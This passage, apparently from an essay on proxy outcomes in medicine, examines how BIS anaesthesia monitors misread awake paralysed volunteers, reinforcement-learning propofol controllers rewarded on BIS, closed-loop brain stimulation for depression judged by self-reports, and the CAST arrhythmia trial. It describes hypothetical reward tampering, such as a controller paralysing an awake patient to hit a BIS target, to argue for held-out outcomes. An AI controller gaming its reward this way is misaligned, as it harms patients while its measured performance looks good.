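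BIS fell after both drugs, even though the volunteers were fully awake. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, well inside the range for surgery, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives medians of 66 after succinylcholine and 73 after rocuronium, which would suggest a sedated patient rather than an anaesthetized one. The index did not return to its starting level until the volunteers could move again. One volunteer said afterwards, "I honestly felt that I was going to die", despite knowing exactly what the researchers were doing.

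The free hand meets all five conditions. BIS is not calculated from its movements, and the monitor cannot detect them. An observer watches the hand, while electrodes on the forehead supply the EEG. Being awake during an operation clearly matters to the patient. The third condition holds only because the cuff kept the relaxant out of the hand. Without the cuff, the drug would have paralyzed the hand too, and the observer would have mistaken an awake volunteer for an unconscious one.

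The cuff also cuts off the arm's blood supply, so anaesthetists can use it for only about 20 minutes. Halder and colleagues note that patients respond with the forearm more often than they later report having been awake, and that those who respond usually don't remember it and felt no pain. A hand signal is therefore good evidence that a patient is conscious but weaker evidence of suffering.

The readings from this experiment show what a badly designed controller could learn, although no algorithm chose the drugs. Suppose a controller can give either a relaxant or propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, and its reward is minus the distance between BIS and a target of 50. The reward is −47 for an awake patient with a BIS of 97. Propofol can bring BIS to 50, for a reward of 0. The relaxant alone gives a reward of −6 in a volunteer whose BIS falls to 44. Propofol still gives the higher reward,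 but some designers also subtract a penalty for each dose of anaesthetic. If those penalties total more than 6 points and there is none for the relaxant, the controller gets a higher reward by paralysing an awake patient. That would be reward tampering, and no one could detect it from BIS, but the patient could reveal it at once by moving a hand kept free of the relaxant.

### The same kind of drug under propofol

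A relaxant may not affect BIS when the patient is deeply anaesthetized. *Part 2* cites a study in which Greif and colleagues gave ten volunteers enough propofol to lower their average BIS from 95 to 40. They then infused the relaxant mivacurium at rates that weakened a test twitch to between 80% and 2% of its normal strength. BIS did not differ significantly between these levels of paralysis.

Forehead muscle activity accounts for much of the contrast with the awake volunteers. In Greif's study, propofol had already reduced this activity from 47 to 27 decibels, a hundredfold drop in power, so the relaxant had almost none left to remove and reduced it no further.

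Jin, Baik and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, explain why muscle activity affects the bispectral index (BIS) more when someone is awake or lightly sedated. BIS combines several features of the EEG, and their weights change with the depth of anaesthesia. Under light sedation, BetaRatio has the most weight. It is the logarithm of the ratio of power at 30–40 Hz to power at 11–20 Hz. Muscles also produce activity at 30–40 Hz.

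Suppose an awake brain produces 2 units of power in the upper band and 20 in the lower. Without muscle activity, the BetaRatio is log₁₀(2/20) = −1. If the face muscles add 18 units to the upper band and, for simplicity, none to the lower, the ratio becomes log₁₀(20/20) = 0. A relaxant that stops the muscle activity returns the ratio to −1, although the brain has not changed. Under deep anaesthesia, other features carry more weight, such as how much of the time the EEG is flat.

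A researcher who tested BIS only in patients already under propofol would have found nothing wrong. The reading fails in people who are awake, and detecting them is the main reason to use the monitor. *Part 1* describes a physician who was awake and paralysed during her own surgery because the propofol had failed to reach her. If that happened under a controller with a target of 50, the relaxant might hold BIS at 73 instead of 97, and the measured error would be only about half the true error. If BIS fell to 44, the controller would reduce the dose even though the patient was awake.

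### The dispute over why BIS falls

Schuller's team concluded that BIS needs muscle activity to show that someone is awake. *Part 2* questions this conclusion. The manufacturer has never fully disclosed the algorithm, and Connor (2022) wrote in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, "We do not actually know what we are measuring." Connor reconstructed the algorithm from the outside, and *Part 2* points out that the reconstruction does not appear to be designed to use muscle activity.

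But a formula can depend on muscle activity without containing a term for it. When Connor added white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, to the EEG, the reconstructed BIS values rose. Muscle activity is also spread over a wide range of frequencies. The way the developers built the index may also have made it depend on muscle activity. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, explain that the developers fitted BIS statistically to a database in which observers had judged people's sedation from their behaviour. If the awake people in that database had normal muscle tone, their muscle activity would have counted as a sign of wakefulness in the fit, whatever the developers intended.

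According to a rival explanation, the afferentation theory, stretch receptors in the muscles help keep the brain aroused. A relaxant would then lower BIS by making the brain less alert, and the reading would be partly right. Schuller's volunteers, however, were answering questions while paralyzed, which fits poorly with this theory. Their 22-channel EEG also did not change during paralysis, apart from the loss of muscle artifact and eye movements.

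Jin and colleagues compared the muscle relaxant rocuronium with a placebo during light anaesthesia. They gave 37 surgical patients propofol until they lost consciousness, held its estimated concentration in the brain constant, and three minutes later injected either rocuronium or salt water. BIS dropped from 76 to 62 in the three minutes before the injection. Afterwards it continued to fall from near 60 in both groups, with no significant difference between them at any point in the next four minutes. Without the placebo group, the researchers could easily have blamed rocuronium for a fall that was happening anyway. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, though, they could have missed a modest effect.

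In the same study, when patients who were still awake closed their eyes for two minutes, BIS fell slightly, by 5.7 points on average, and forehead muscle activity declined. Closing the eyes also changes the EEG, so this result does not isolate the muscles' contribution.

On balance, muscle activity seems to raise BIS in awake people and to matter little in deeply anaesthetized ones, but its effect at the levels in between is unsettled. A held-out outcome can reveal an error before anyone can explain it. The volunteers' hand signals showed that BIS was wrong, whatever the cause, because the signals did not depend on any theory of the EEG.

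### Other monitors and other EEG measures

Switching to another brand of monitor would not have helped much. Schuller's team played the volunteers' EEG recordings into an Entropy monitor, which analyses the signal differently from BIS. Its main index fell below 60 in eight of nine trials with rocuronium and nine of ten with succinylcholine. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, played recordings of awake paralysis into a third monitor, the Conox. Its index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of its values during paralysis were below 60.

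The matching total of 19 trials suggests that all of these results come from the same ten people. If so, they are strong evidence about how the monitors respond to such recordings but weaker evidence about how often the problem would occur in patients. They also illustrate the fourth condition, because three devices that read the same forehead signal do not provide three independent measurements.

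Halder and colleagues asked whether newer research measures avoid the problem. They reanalysed recordings that an Australian team had made between 2006 and 2008. Ten volunteers enrolled, but four could not tolerate a breathing mask in the throat while awake, leaving six. The team recorded each of the six awake, then awake and paralysed, then paralysed and deeply sedated with propofol. Halder and colleagues took two minutes of recording from each state and cut them into overlapping 5-second segments.

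Researchers trained a classifier to separate normal wakefulness from sedation, using data from five volunteers, and tested it on the sixth. Measures of consciousness are usually validated in a similar way, and several passed this test almost perfectly. The researchers then gave the classifier the segments in which the volunteer was awake but paralysed, all of which it should have labelled as aware.

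| EEG measure | Awake but paralysed segments labelled as aware |
|---|---|
| Alpha power (8–13 Hz) | 93% |
| Gamma power (26–45 Hz) | 1% |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0% |

Lempel-Ziv complexity estimates how varied a signal is, roughly by how hard it is to compress. It averaged 0.84 in normal wakefulness, 0.62 in awake paralysis and 0.55 in sedation with paralysis. The relaxant alone therefore produced about three quarters of the total drop. In the usual validation, which compares only the first and last states, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of losing consciousness.

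The good result for alpha power needs caution because its 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97% and different anaesthetics change alpha activity in different ways. The best of the 55 measures that Halder and colleagues tried relied on average power between 1 and 20 Hz, but with so many measures and only six people, some would do well by luck. The team also had to remove the cuff before giving propofol, so nobody could confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious. The failures in awake paralysis are more certain because the researchers knew those volunteers were awake.

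### Controllers that earn reward from BIS

Moore and colleagues trained a learning controller for propofol in simulation, then used it in people. Every 5 seconds, the controller calculated how far BIS was from its target and whether the gap was growing, then chose one of 15 infusion rates between 0 and 6 millilitres a minute. The reward was *r* = −|BIS − target|, which penalized a reading 10 points too high as much as one 10 points too low. In the training simulation, the patient's BIS depended on the concentration of propofol, with random variation in how quickly the drug took effect. The researchers then tested the controller on 1,000 simulated patients with added noise and different sensitivities to the drug. Neither simulation modelled consciousness separately from BIS.

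The researchers trained the controller for 50 million episodes, then tested it on 15 healthy volunteers. It held each volunteer near a BIS of 40 and near 60, for about half an hour each, while an electric stimulus to the thigh imitated the pain of surgery. According to the paper's summary, the median volunteer stayed within 5 points of the target 85.5% of the time, above the goal of 80%, but the figures for individual volunteers give a median of 76.1%. The two medians may cover different parts of the sessions.

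Whichever figure is right, it comes from BIS, as do the paper's other measures of control. BIS was the controller's input, the basis for its reward and the measure used to evaluate it. It fails the first, second and fourth conditions outright, so the results show that the controller could keep BIS near a target, but not whether the volunteers were suitably anaesthetized. Moore and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that nobody had linked particular values of these scores to better clinical outcomes.

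Moore and colleagues cite evidence that fast fluctuations in BIS reflect a lack of pain relief more than a lack of unconsciousness. When BIS rises during a painful stimulus, the controller can only give more propofol, which may lower BIS but does not relieve pain. The volunteer with the worst score in the study had a cold and coughed hard during the session. Their BIS was within 5 points of the lower target only 28% of the time. Coughing uses muscles that can raise BIS, so the score may partly reflect the cough and not the depth of anaesthesia. A separate measure of responsiveness could have helped to show whether the cough affected the score.

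The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) calls BIS a surrogate measure but credits learning controllers that use it with an overall improvement in patient outcomes. Moore's study cannot support that claim, because it compared the controller's BIS scores with figures from earlier papers and had no group of patients receiving ordinary care.

Most later work has stayed in simulation. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2021), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network instead of the table in which earlier controllers stored their rules. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists a 2025 controller by Zhang and Wang that beat a conventional one in simulation. The comparison was based on how long each controller kept BIS between 40 and 60 and how much propofol it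 used. Studies of BIS control have often defined success by that range, according to *A Brain-Machine Interface for Control of Medically-Induced Coma*.

Some designers no longer use BIS as the only target. The reward in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023) depends on keeping vital signs within set ranges, and it changes in steps so that the controller does not react to brief abnormal readings. The review reports that its evaluation included agreement with the doses that clinicians had chosen. The controller cannot influence those doses, but agreement with them measures imitation, which helps patients only if the clinicians were right. The controller in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* is rewarded for a score of 3 to 4 on a clinical sedation scale and a mean blood pressure of 65 to 85 mmHg,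 and penalized for increasing the dose. Staff score the scale by observing the patient, which makes it closer to a clinical outcome than BIS. But because the scale is part of the reward, it no longer meets the first condition, and the designers need another measure to judge the controller.

All these controllers choose anaesthetics or sedatives, not muscle relaxants, so none of them could learn to paralyse an awake patient. Relaxants that someone else gives can still distort the reading. *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* lists things unrelated to muscle that can also make BIS a poor guide, including pacemakers, warming blankets that blow air, the anaesthetic ketamine and low blood sugar.

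### What surgical patients can report, and what happens to them

Hand signals work in a short experiment, but to judge a monitor or a controller in ordinary surgery, researchers need outcomes they can collect from thousands of patients. The obvious one is whether patients remember being awake. Moore and colleagues report an incidence of 0.13% for such memories, and Halder and colleagues report about 1 in 900.

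Detecting an effect on an outcome this rare requires very large trials. Suppose the true rate is 0.13% and a better controller would halve it. A trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 1,000 patients in each group, we would expect about one case in one group and one or none in the other.

Memory also fails the third condition. Propofol impairs memory formation, as Halder and colleagues note in discussing their sedated volunteers, none of whom recalled anything. A controller that gave just enough propofol to erase the memory of waking, but not enough to prevent the waking itself, would do well on interviews after surgery. That result differs from keeping the patient unconscious, though some people might accept it because distress that nobody remembers may do less lasting harm. Only something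 like the free forearm can distinguish the two.

*Part 2* counts at least six clinical trials in which BIS monitoring reduced awareness during surgery. Because these trials allowed muscle relaxants, the author takes them as evidence that BIS can to some extent distinguish waking patients from unconscious ones. That is a fair argument against dismissing the index because it failed in ten paralysed volunteers. But the evidence is less uniform than the count suggests. In two trials led by Michael Avidan, the comparison group had an alarm on the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath, so those trials can show whether BIS does better than a gas alarm, but not whether it does better than ordinary care. The author also wants a new trial in which patients stay deeply paralysed throughout anaesthesia, where the failure in the volunteers would matter most.

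Even a clear benefit in such trials would not show that BIS is safe as a reward, because the trials test the index when it is used by anaesthetists who are not trying to maximize it. An anaesthetist also knows which drugs the patient has received, watches the blood pressure and can ignore an implausible reading. *Part 2* gives the example of a sleeping person and an anaesthetized patient who both have a BIS of 60. A scalpel would immediately wake the sleeping person but usually not the anaesthetized patient. A controller that receives only BIS lacks the context that an anaesthetist uses to tell these cases apart.

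Illness and death after surgery are better held-out outcomes in one respect, because a drug can lower the number of recorded deaths only by keeping patients alive. But many things besides anaesthesia affect them. Moore and colleagues cite a report that deep anaesthesia (BIS below 45) may cause later illness, and add that this needs confirmation. Frail patients might reach a low BIS on an ordinary dose and also be more likely to fall ill, in which case raising their BIS would not protect them. To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign patients to lighter or deeper anaesthesia and compare how many in each group fall ill.

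### The conditions applied to a brain stimulator

The clinical measures in Gao's study of four patients differ in how well they meet the conditions.

| Measure | Outside the reward | Unseen by the controller | Moved only through the patient's condition | Separate instrument or observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuffed forearm, in anaesthesia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Memory of surgery | yes | yes | no, propofol impairs memory | yes |
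| Beta amplitude, in Gao's study | no | no | no, artifact can change it | no |
| Hand speed, in Gao's study | mostly | not entirely | mostly | yes |
| Patient's rating, in Gao's study | mostly | yes | no, mood can change it | yes |

Hand speed and the patient's rating are marked "mostly" in the first column because Gao's team used them to help choose between controllers. Each such use makes an outcome a little less independent of the controller, and the loss adds up over repeated rounds.

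The hand test also shows how a controller can get partial information about an outcome without receiving the score. By the end of the 10-second test, half of the 20 seconds of beta amplitude used for the controller's next decision had been recorded during the test. Beta activity changes during voluntary movement, so the stimulation current may by then have differed from the current a minute earlier. Researchers could check this by comparing stimulation during the test with stimulation during the rest of the session. If the two differ, the hand speed partly reflects a setting the patient rarely receives.

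Schuller's team used a cuff to isolate the forearm, but no one can isolate the part of the patient that reports the outcome. A motion sensor is outside the brain and measures something the patient can use, although a patient who feels more energetic may try harder. The patient's own rating is closer to what they care about, but it comes from the same brain that the electrode is stimulating.

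## Mood and self-report as outcomes that stimulation can alter directly

In Parkinson's disease, researchers can check patients' symptom ratings against how fast they can move a hand. Depression has no comparable check or laboratory test, and clinicians track it mostly by asking people how they feel. Deep brain stimulation for depression also targets circuits involved in mood and reward, so the current can directly change the answers patients give.

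On a depression questionnaire with six items, each scored from 0 to 4 with lower scores meaning less depression, two currents could lower the total by the same 6 points in different ways. One might relieve fatigue and apathy by 3 points each, while the other makes the patient answer every item one point more cheerfully. The item scores would distinguish these two currents, but real results are harder to interpret. Runia, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression*, reviewed patients' charts and found broad improvement. Either a full recovery or a general lift in how patients answer would produce that result.

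Mood can also affect how people rate other outcomes. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight people with Parkinson's disease answered short questionnaires during daily life. Overall well-being was significantly higher with adaptive than with conventional stimulation, while movement showed only a trend towards improvement. The patients may have improved in a way that the movement question missed, or their mood may have improved while their movement stayed much the same.

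### Knowing that the current is on

Some patients feel tingling, warmth or a surge of energy when the current rises. A patient who notices this may expect to improve and give better ratings as a result, and an interviewer who sees the reaction may score more generously. Trials try to prevent both by blinding, or keeping patients and raters unaware of who is receiving which treatment, but blinding is often partial. In the ADAPT-PD trial of adaptive stimulation, according to Fleeting and colleagues, participants did not know which of the two adaptive modes they were receiving, but they knew when they had switched from conventional to adaptive stimulation. The trial's gains in time with good symptom control come from the unblinded comparison between conventional and adaptive stimulation.

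Krystal, Chang and colleagues, in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, summarize the two largest sham-controlled trials of conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS) for depression. In the first, with 29 patients, 20% responded to active stimulation and 14% to sham. In the second, with 90 patients, the figures were 20% and 17%, and the sponsors stopped the trial halfway because it was unlikely to succeed.

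The 90-patient trial then continued without blinding. *Closed-loop neurostimulation for the treatment of psychiatric disorders* (Sellers, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports response rates of 29%, 53% and 49% after 12, 18 and 24 months among the 77 patients followed. By then every patient knew that their stimulator was on, and no group stayed on sham for comparison. DBS for depression may need more than six months to work, but these later figures cannot separate a slow benefit from expectation or from ordinary fluctuations in the illness.

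A recent trial in Shanghai leaves the same gap. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, by Linbin Wang and colleagues, describes 26 patients who had at least six months of unblinded stimulation, then two weeks of active and two weeks of sham stimulation in random order. HealthDay's *Deep brain stimulation yields improvements in refractory depression* (2025) calls the study a randomized trial and reports a 50% response rate and a 35% remission rate, but both figures come from the unblinded phase. Wang's team submitted the blinded results for publication elsewhere. After six months of stimulation, some patients would probably notice when it was off, so even those results will need a check on whether patients could tell active from sham stimulation.

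### One patient, step by step

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of closed-loop stimulation for depression. The patient, treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Neither several antidepressant combinations nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped her.

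Surgeons first placed ten temporary electrodes on both sides of her brain, in five regions linked to mood. The team recorded her brain activity continuously for ten days while she completed 335 ratings of depression and anxiety. The researchers sorted the ratings into a high-symptom and a low-symptom state, then compared 35 fifteen-minute recordings to find brain activity that distinguished the two states. Gamma power in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was enough to identify the high-symptom state with an average accuracy of 77%.

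During the same ten days, Scangos and colleagues stimulated different sites and asked the patient how she felt. Stimulating the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum, part of the reward circuit, gave the most consistent relief, with improvement in 11 of 13 trials at the chosen contacts. This site also had strong connections to the amygdala. Five trials had both ratings and usable recordings. Amygdala gamma power fell in the two trials when symptoms improved and in none of the other three. The team suggests that lowering amygdala gamma may be necessary for improvement, but five trials are little evidence for that claim.

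The surgeons then removed the temporary electrodes and implanted a NeuroPace RNS System, a device approved for epilepsy, with one lead in the right amygdala and another in the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum. New recordings confirmed that gamma power rose and fell with her ratings. Whenever gamma power crossed a fixed threshold, the device delivered six seconds of stimulation at 1 milliamp, which she could not feel. She did feel the current at 2 milliamps or through other contacts, and in some trials her symptoms responded less well.

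The device detected high gamma power 468 times a day on average, mostly in the daytime. The team capped stimulation at 300 bursts, or 30 minutes, a day so that evening bursts would not disturb her sleep. The cap makes the treatment less responsive than "closed-loop" suggests. If the daily counts followed a bell curve with that average and the reported standard deviation of 206, the device would reach its cap on about four days in five. On those days she would receive the same total dose however depressed she was, and gamma power would affect only the timing of the bursts.

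Her score on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a clinician's interview scored from 0 to 60, was 33 before treatment. It was 14 after 12 days and several months later was below 10, which the paper defines as remission. On a scale she filled in herself, depression dropped from 77 to 23 by the first morning and averaged 10 over the following week.

The baseline for the self-rated figures is weak because the average for the week before treatment comes from only three ratings, compared with 31 for the week after. Her ratings also varied a great deal with her circumstances. During the ten days of mapping, when she was in hospital with a team attending to her and testing stimulation, her ratings on the same scale had averaged 26, close to the score on that first morning.

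The patient did not know the location or settings of the stimulation, and the clinicians were "usually but not always blinded". There was no sham period to compare with the before-and-after scores. Scangos and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete blinding, or physical sensations from the current, might have influenced her response, and write that the study was not meant to establish efficacy. UCSF and one of the senior researchers, Edward Chang, hold patents on brain stimulation for neuropsychiatric disorders.

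The case still provides some evidence. According to the paper, about 3.5% of patients with treatment-resistant depression reach remission within a year under usual care, so a chance recovery within months of switching on the device would be unusual. The team also compared her daily ratings with the daily number of detections over two months and found that the two rose and fell together far more closely than in 10,000 scrambled versions of the data. This supports gamma power as a sign of her mood, but it does not show that stimulation caused the recovery. A single patient can show that the procedure is possible. Showing cause and effect in one patient would take repeated periods of real and sham stimulation in random order, and the paper describes switching the device on only once.

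Her self-reports also shaped the treatment from the start. The team chose the biomarker because it matched her ratings and the site because stimulation there improved them. She found stimulation "pleasurable/energizing" at the contacts where the effect was strongest. Suppose one site relieves depression by 6 points, and another relieves it by 2 but also makes the patient answer 5 points more cheerfully. A search guided by ratings would pick the second site because it appears to give 7 points of relief. Choosing settings by hand can favour a misleading one in Parkinson's disease in the same way, though here the distortion would arise in the patient rather than the amplifier.

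### The three-condition trial that followed

She was the first participant in a trial called PReSiDio. Its final stage compares three conditions, which Lampert and colleagues list as stimulation triggered by the biomarker, intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule, and sham. According to trials.co, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, each patient receives six weeks of each condition in random order and repeats the sequence after six months of further treatment. The primary outcome is the change in MADRS score. According to Syfrah's copy of the entry, raters collect these scores every two weeks.

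Comparing triggered stimulation with sham tests whether the current helps at all. Comparing it with the fixed schedule tests whether the biomarker adds anything, which is uncertain because of the daily cap. The fixed schedule also controls for expectation better than sham does, because both conditions deliver current and patients cannot tell them apart by whether the device seems to be on. It does not protect against a current that raises ratings directly, since the current would raise them in both conditions.

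As of October 2026, this crossover appears to have no published results. DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, last updated in August 2026, lists the trial as recruiting, with 12 participants planned and primary completion expected in 2030. Krystal and colleagues, who run the trial, say in their slides that it has already established that brain stimulation can produce immediate antidepressant effects, but they give no crossover figures. With 12 patients, a within-patient comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. If that standard deviation were 10 MADRS points, the trial could easily miss a true benefit of 6 points.

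A sister trial for depression in bipolar II disorder, UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*, adds a precaution by randomizing when the comparison begins. Participants stay on their best closed-loop settings for an extra zero, two or four weeks beforehand, so neither they nor the rater knows the date of the first possible change. Each condition then lasts 12 weeks. The delay doesn't hide how a change feels, so a patient whose mood collapses during sham may still guess correctly that they are receiving it.

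The closest completed comparison is in chronic pain, which researchers also measure by asking patients. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports on a UCSF preprint in which six people underwent ten days of mapping and five who responded received permanent devices. In a double-blind crossover, personalized closed-loop stimulation relieved pain better than sham. If the preprint holds up, such a device can beat sham on self-report under blinding. The result provides little evidence about patients who do not respond during mapping, because they are not included in the comparison.

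### What five psychiatric studies measured

So far, researchers have not judged these devices by the brain signal alone. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues, 2025) identified five eligible studies, with 11 patients in total. All five used clinical or self-reported scores, and two also tracked the change in the biomarker.

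| Study | Disorder and patients | Clinical or self-reported measures | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scangos, 2021 | Depression, 1 | Depression interviews and self-ratings | Amygdala gamma power |
| Provenza, 2021 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder, 5 | Symptom interview, self-rated intensity | Facial expression, head movement, heart activity, scalp EEG |
| Shivacharan, 2022 | Binge eating, 2 | Self-reported episodes and their severity | Body weight |
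| Gill, 2023 | Post-traumatic stress disorder, 2 | Symptom interview and questionnaire | Amygdala theta power |
| Nho, 2024 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder, 1 | Symptom interview, self-report | None listed |

The weakness is that the main evidence in every study depends on the patient's own account. The overview also describes the results as changes from early to late treatment, not as differences from sham. Four of the five studies met their main endpoint, and the fifth did not specify one.

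Body weight comes closest to a held-out outcome, because a scale's reading does not depend on the person's mood. It is still an imperfect measure of binge eating, since a current that dulled all appetite or made someone restless would also lower weight. A current that produces a smile directly changes the facial expression score, even though software does the scoring. The biomarkers cannot serve as independent checks, because the researchers chose them by how well they matched the patients' reports.

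### Patients who wanted more

Two published cases show what can happen when stimulation feels good. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman with chronic pain who could adjust her own thalamic stimulator and discovered that it produced erotic sensations. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged others to limit her access, then soon demanded the device back.

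The second case is less dramatic and closer to present practice. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and an anxiety disorder who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward circuit. Raising the voltage made him feel happier, until he found the feeling overwhelming. A lower setting already controlled his symptoms, but he asked for a higher one to be a little happier in daily life, and his doctor refused.

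In that case, a doctor decided whether to act on the request. An algorithm that takes ratings as its reward would keep raising the current as long as the ratings improved. Such algorithms are already used to choose settings. Lampert and colleagues describe Bayesian optimization, which fits a curve to a patient's past responses, tries the setting that looks most promising, and updates the curve. Because there is no standard measure of success, some teams let patients compare each setting with the last, like "trying on glasses". This comparison suits tremor better than mood, because stimulation that changes a patient's mood can also change how the patient judges the setting.

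The patient in the depression case had no dial to control her RNS device and could not feel its bursts of current. But if the bursts are rewarding and gamma power triggers them, her brain could in principle learn to produce gamma power more often, much as the rats in the 1954 experiments learned to press a button. Nothing in the case suggests that this happened, and the daily cap would limit the dose if it did.

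### If feeling better is the outcome

These cases raise an objection to the idea of a held-out outcome in psychiatry. Doctors who treat depression with stimulation intend the current to change the patient's mood and, through it, the rating, even though the same effect counted as tampering in a movement disorder. If a patient has stopped feeling depressed, it is hard to see what other fact a researcher could hold out.

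The objection is right that a patient's report is not a proxy for mood in the way that gamma power is, and that no recording could entitle a doctor to tell a person who has felt well for a year that the depression is still there. But a depression score covers more than current mood. Clinicians diagnose the illness when someone has at least five of nine symptoms, which may include fatigue and loss of interest, and Sellers and colleagues note that an episode lasts from weeks to years. Bipolar disorder shows even more clearly that a person can feel good without being well. In a manic episode, a person may feel better than ever while spending recklessly and hardly sleeping. The UCSF bipolar trial requires participants to keep taking medication against mania throughout. Portenoy's patient sought the stimulation constantly while the rest of her life deteriorated. The held-out outcome can therefore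 be how the person lives over time, although stimulation can affect each measure of this to a different degree.

Blinding raters protects mood scores less than its reputation suggests, because raters mostly record what patients say. If stimulation makes a patient describe the past week more cheerfully, even a perfectly blinded rater will record that description. Blinding does keep the clinician's hopes out of the score, which matters in small trials run by the people who designed the device.

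Daily functioning is harder for stimulation to alter directly than mood or self-report. Researchers can use records or sensors instead of another questionnaire to measure whether someone gets out of bed, goes to work or answers messages, so the results do not depend on how people describe themselves. Stimulation can still change activity by increasing drive, and a restless patient may look productive for a few weeks. Standard measures of functioning may also miss what matters to the person. Fleeting and colleagues report that people with Parkinson's disease felt that DBS had restored personal characteristics they valued, a change that the usual scales did not capture.

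Freedom from relapse tests whether an improvement lasts. Scangos and colleagues note that the immediate lift in mood from stimulating this region does not always last under continuous stimulation, so a patient who had only a brief pleasant effect would tend to relapse within months. However, a current that kept producing the same lift would pass the test for as long as it stayed on. Researchers can interrupt the current to see whether the improvement depends on it, but doing so carries its own risks.

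Because an informant, such as a partner or close friend, has no electrode, stimulation can affect their judgement only through what the patient does. Informants also see the patient's mornings, arguments and bank statements, which a clinician does not, and are well placed to notice cheerful overspending that a mood scale would score as improvement. But they know about the operation and want it to have worked, so they need blinding as much as the patient does. The bipolar trial excludes people who live alone with no prospect of a caregiver after the hospital stay, so most participants should have someone to ask.

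The patient's own later judgement carries the most moral weight, but it is also the outcome that stimulation can alter most directly, because deciding whether a treatment has been worthwhile uses circuits that DBS can change. In work that Fleeting and colleagues describe, closed-loop stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus made nine patients more averse to risk in a card game than they were without it. Asking the patient with the current off does not settle the matter, because returning depression can bias the judgement against the treatment as unfairly as euphoria can bias it in favour. Portenoy's patient gave both favourable and unfavourable judgements, sometimes within a short time, and neither is obviously the real one.

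A statement written before surgery avoids part of this difficulty, because stimulation cannot have influenced it. The patient could record what would count as success, such as returning to work or enjoying time with their children, and what would be too much. Someone still has to judge later whether the goals have been met, and people are entitled to change their goals after recovering from a long illness. But if a patient whose goal was to return to work now wants only a higher voltage, the statement gives the doctor and patient something specific to discuss before anyone changes the setting.

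## How to test whether a biomarker is a causal mediator

A held-out outcome can reveal that a controller's reward has led it astray, but only after patients have received the stimulation. Researchers can prevent some of these failures by testing the biomarker before any controller earns reward for changing it. The test should show that the biomarker is a causal mediator, meaning that the treatment helps the patient by changing it. Many useful biomarkers have some other link to the outcome:

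- A correlate rises and falls with the patient's condition. Amygdala gamma power did this in the UCSF patient with depression.
- A predictor of response, measured before treatment, separates patients who are likely to benefit from those who are not. If people with a large beta peak before surgery improved more than people without one, the peak would predict response, whether or not lowering it helped anyone.
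- A surrogate endpoint takes the place of the clinical outcome in a study. BIS had this role when Moore's team judged their propofol controller by how closely it kept BIS to a target.
- A causal mediator carries the treatment's effect to the outcome. Beta power would be one if stimulation relieved stiffness by lowering it.

One signal can have several of these roles, but each role needs its own evidence. A mediator must also be something in the brain, because a recorded value cannot itself improve walking. Before testing for mediation, researchers therefore have to show that the recording accurately follows the oscillation at the currents they use. If it does, *m* can stand for the oscillation itself, as in the calculations below.

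### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The standard example of a misleading biomarker comes from cardiology. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to suppress the beats with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether three such drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) reduced the risk of death.

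The patients had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed the beats on a portable heart monitor. By 30 March 1989 they had succeeded in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to active drug or placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

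| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, *Final report CAST study* (1991).

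Only patients whose premature beats had been suppressed by a drug could enter the randomized phase. A controller rewarded for reducing premature beats would therefore have kept these patients on the drugs.

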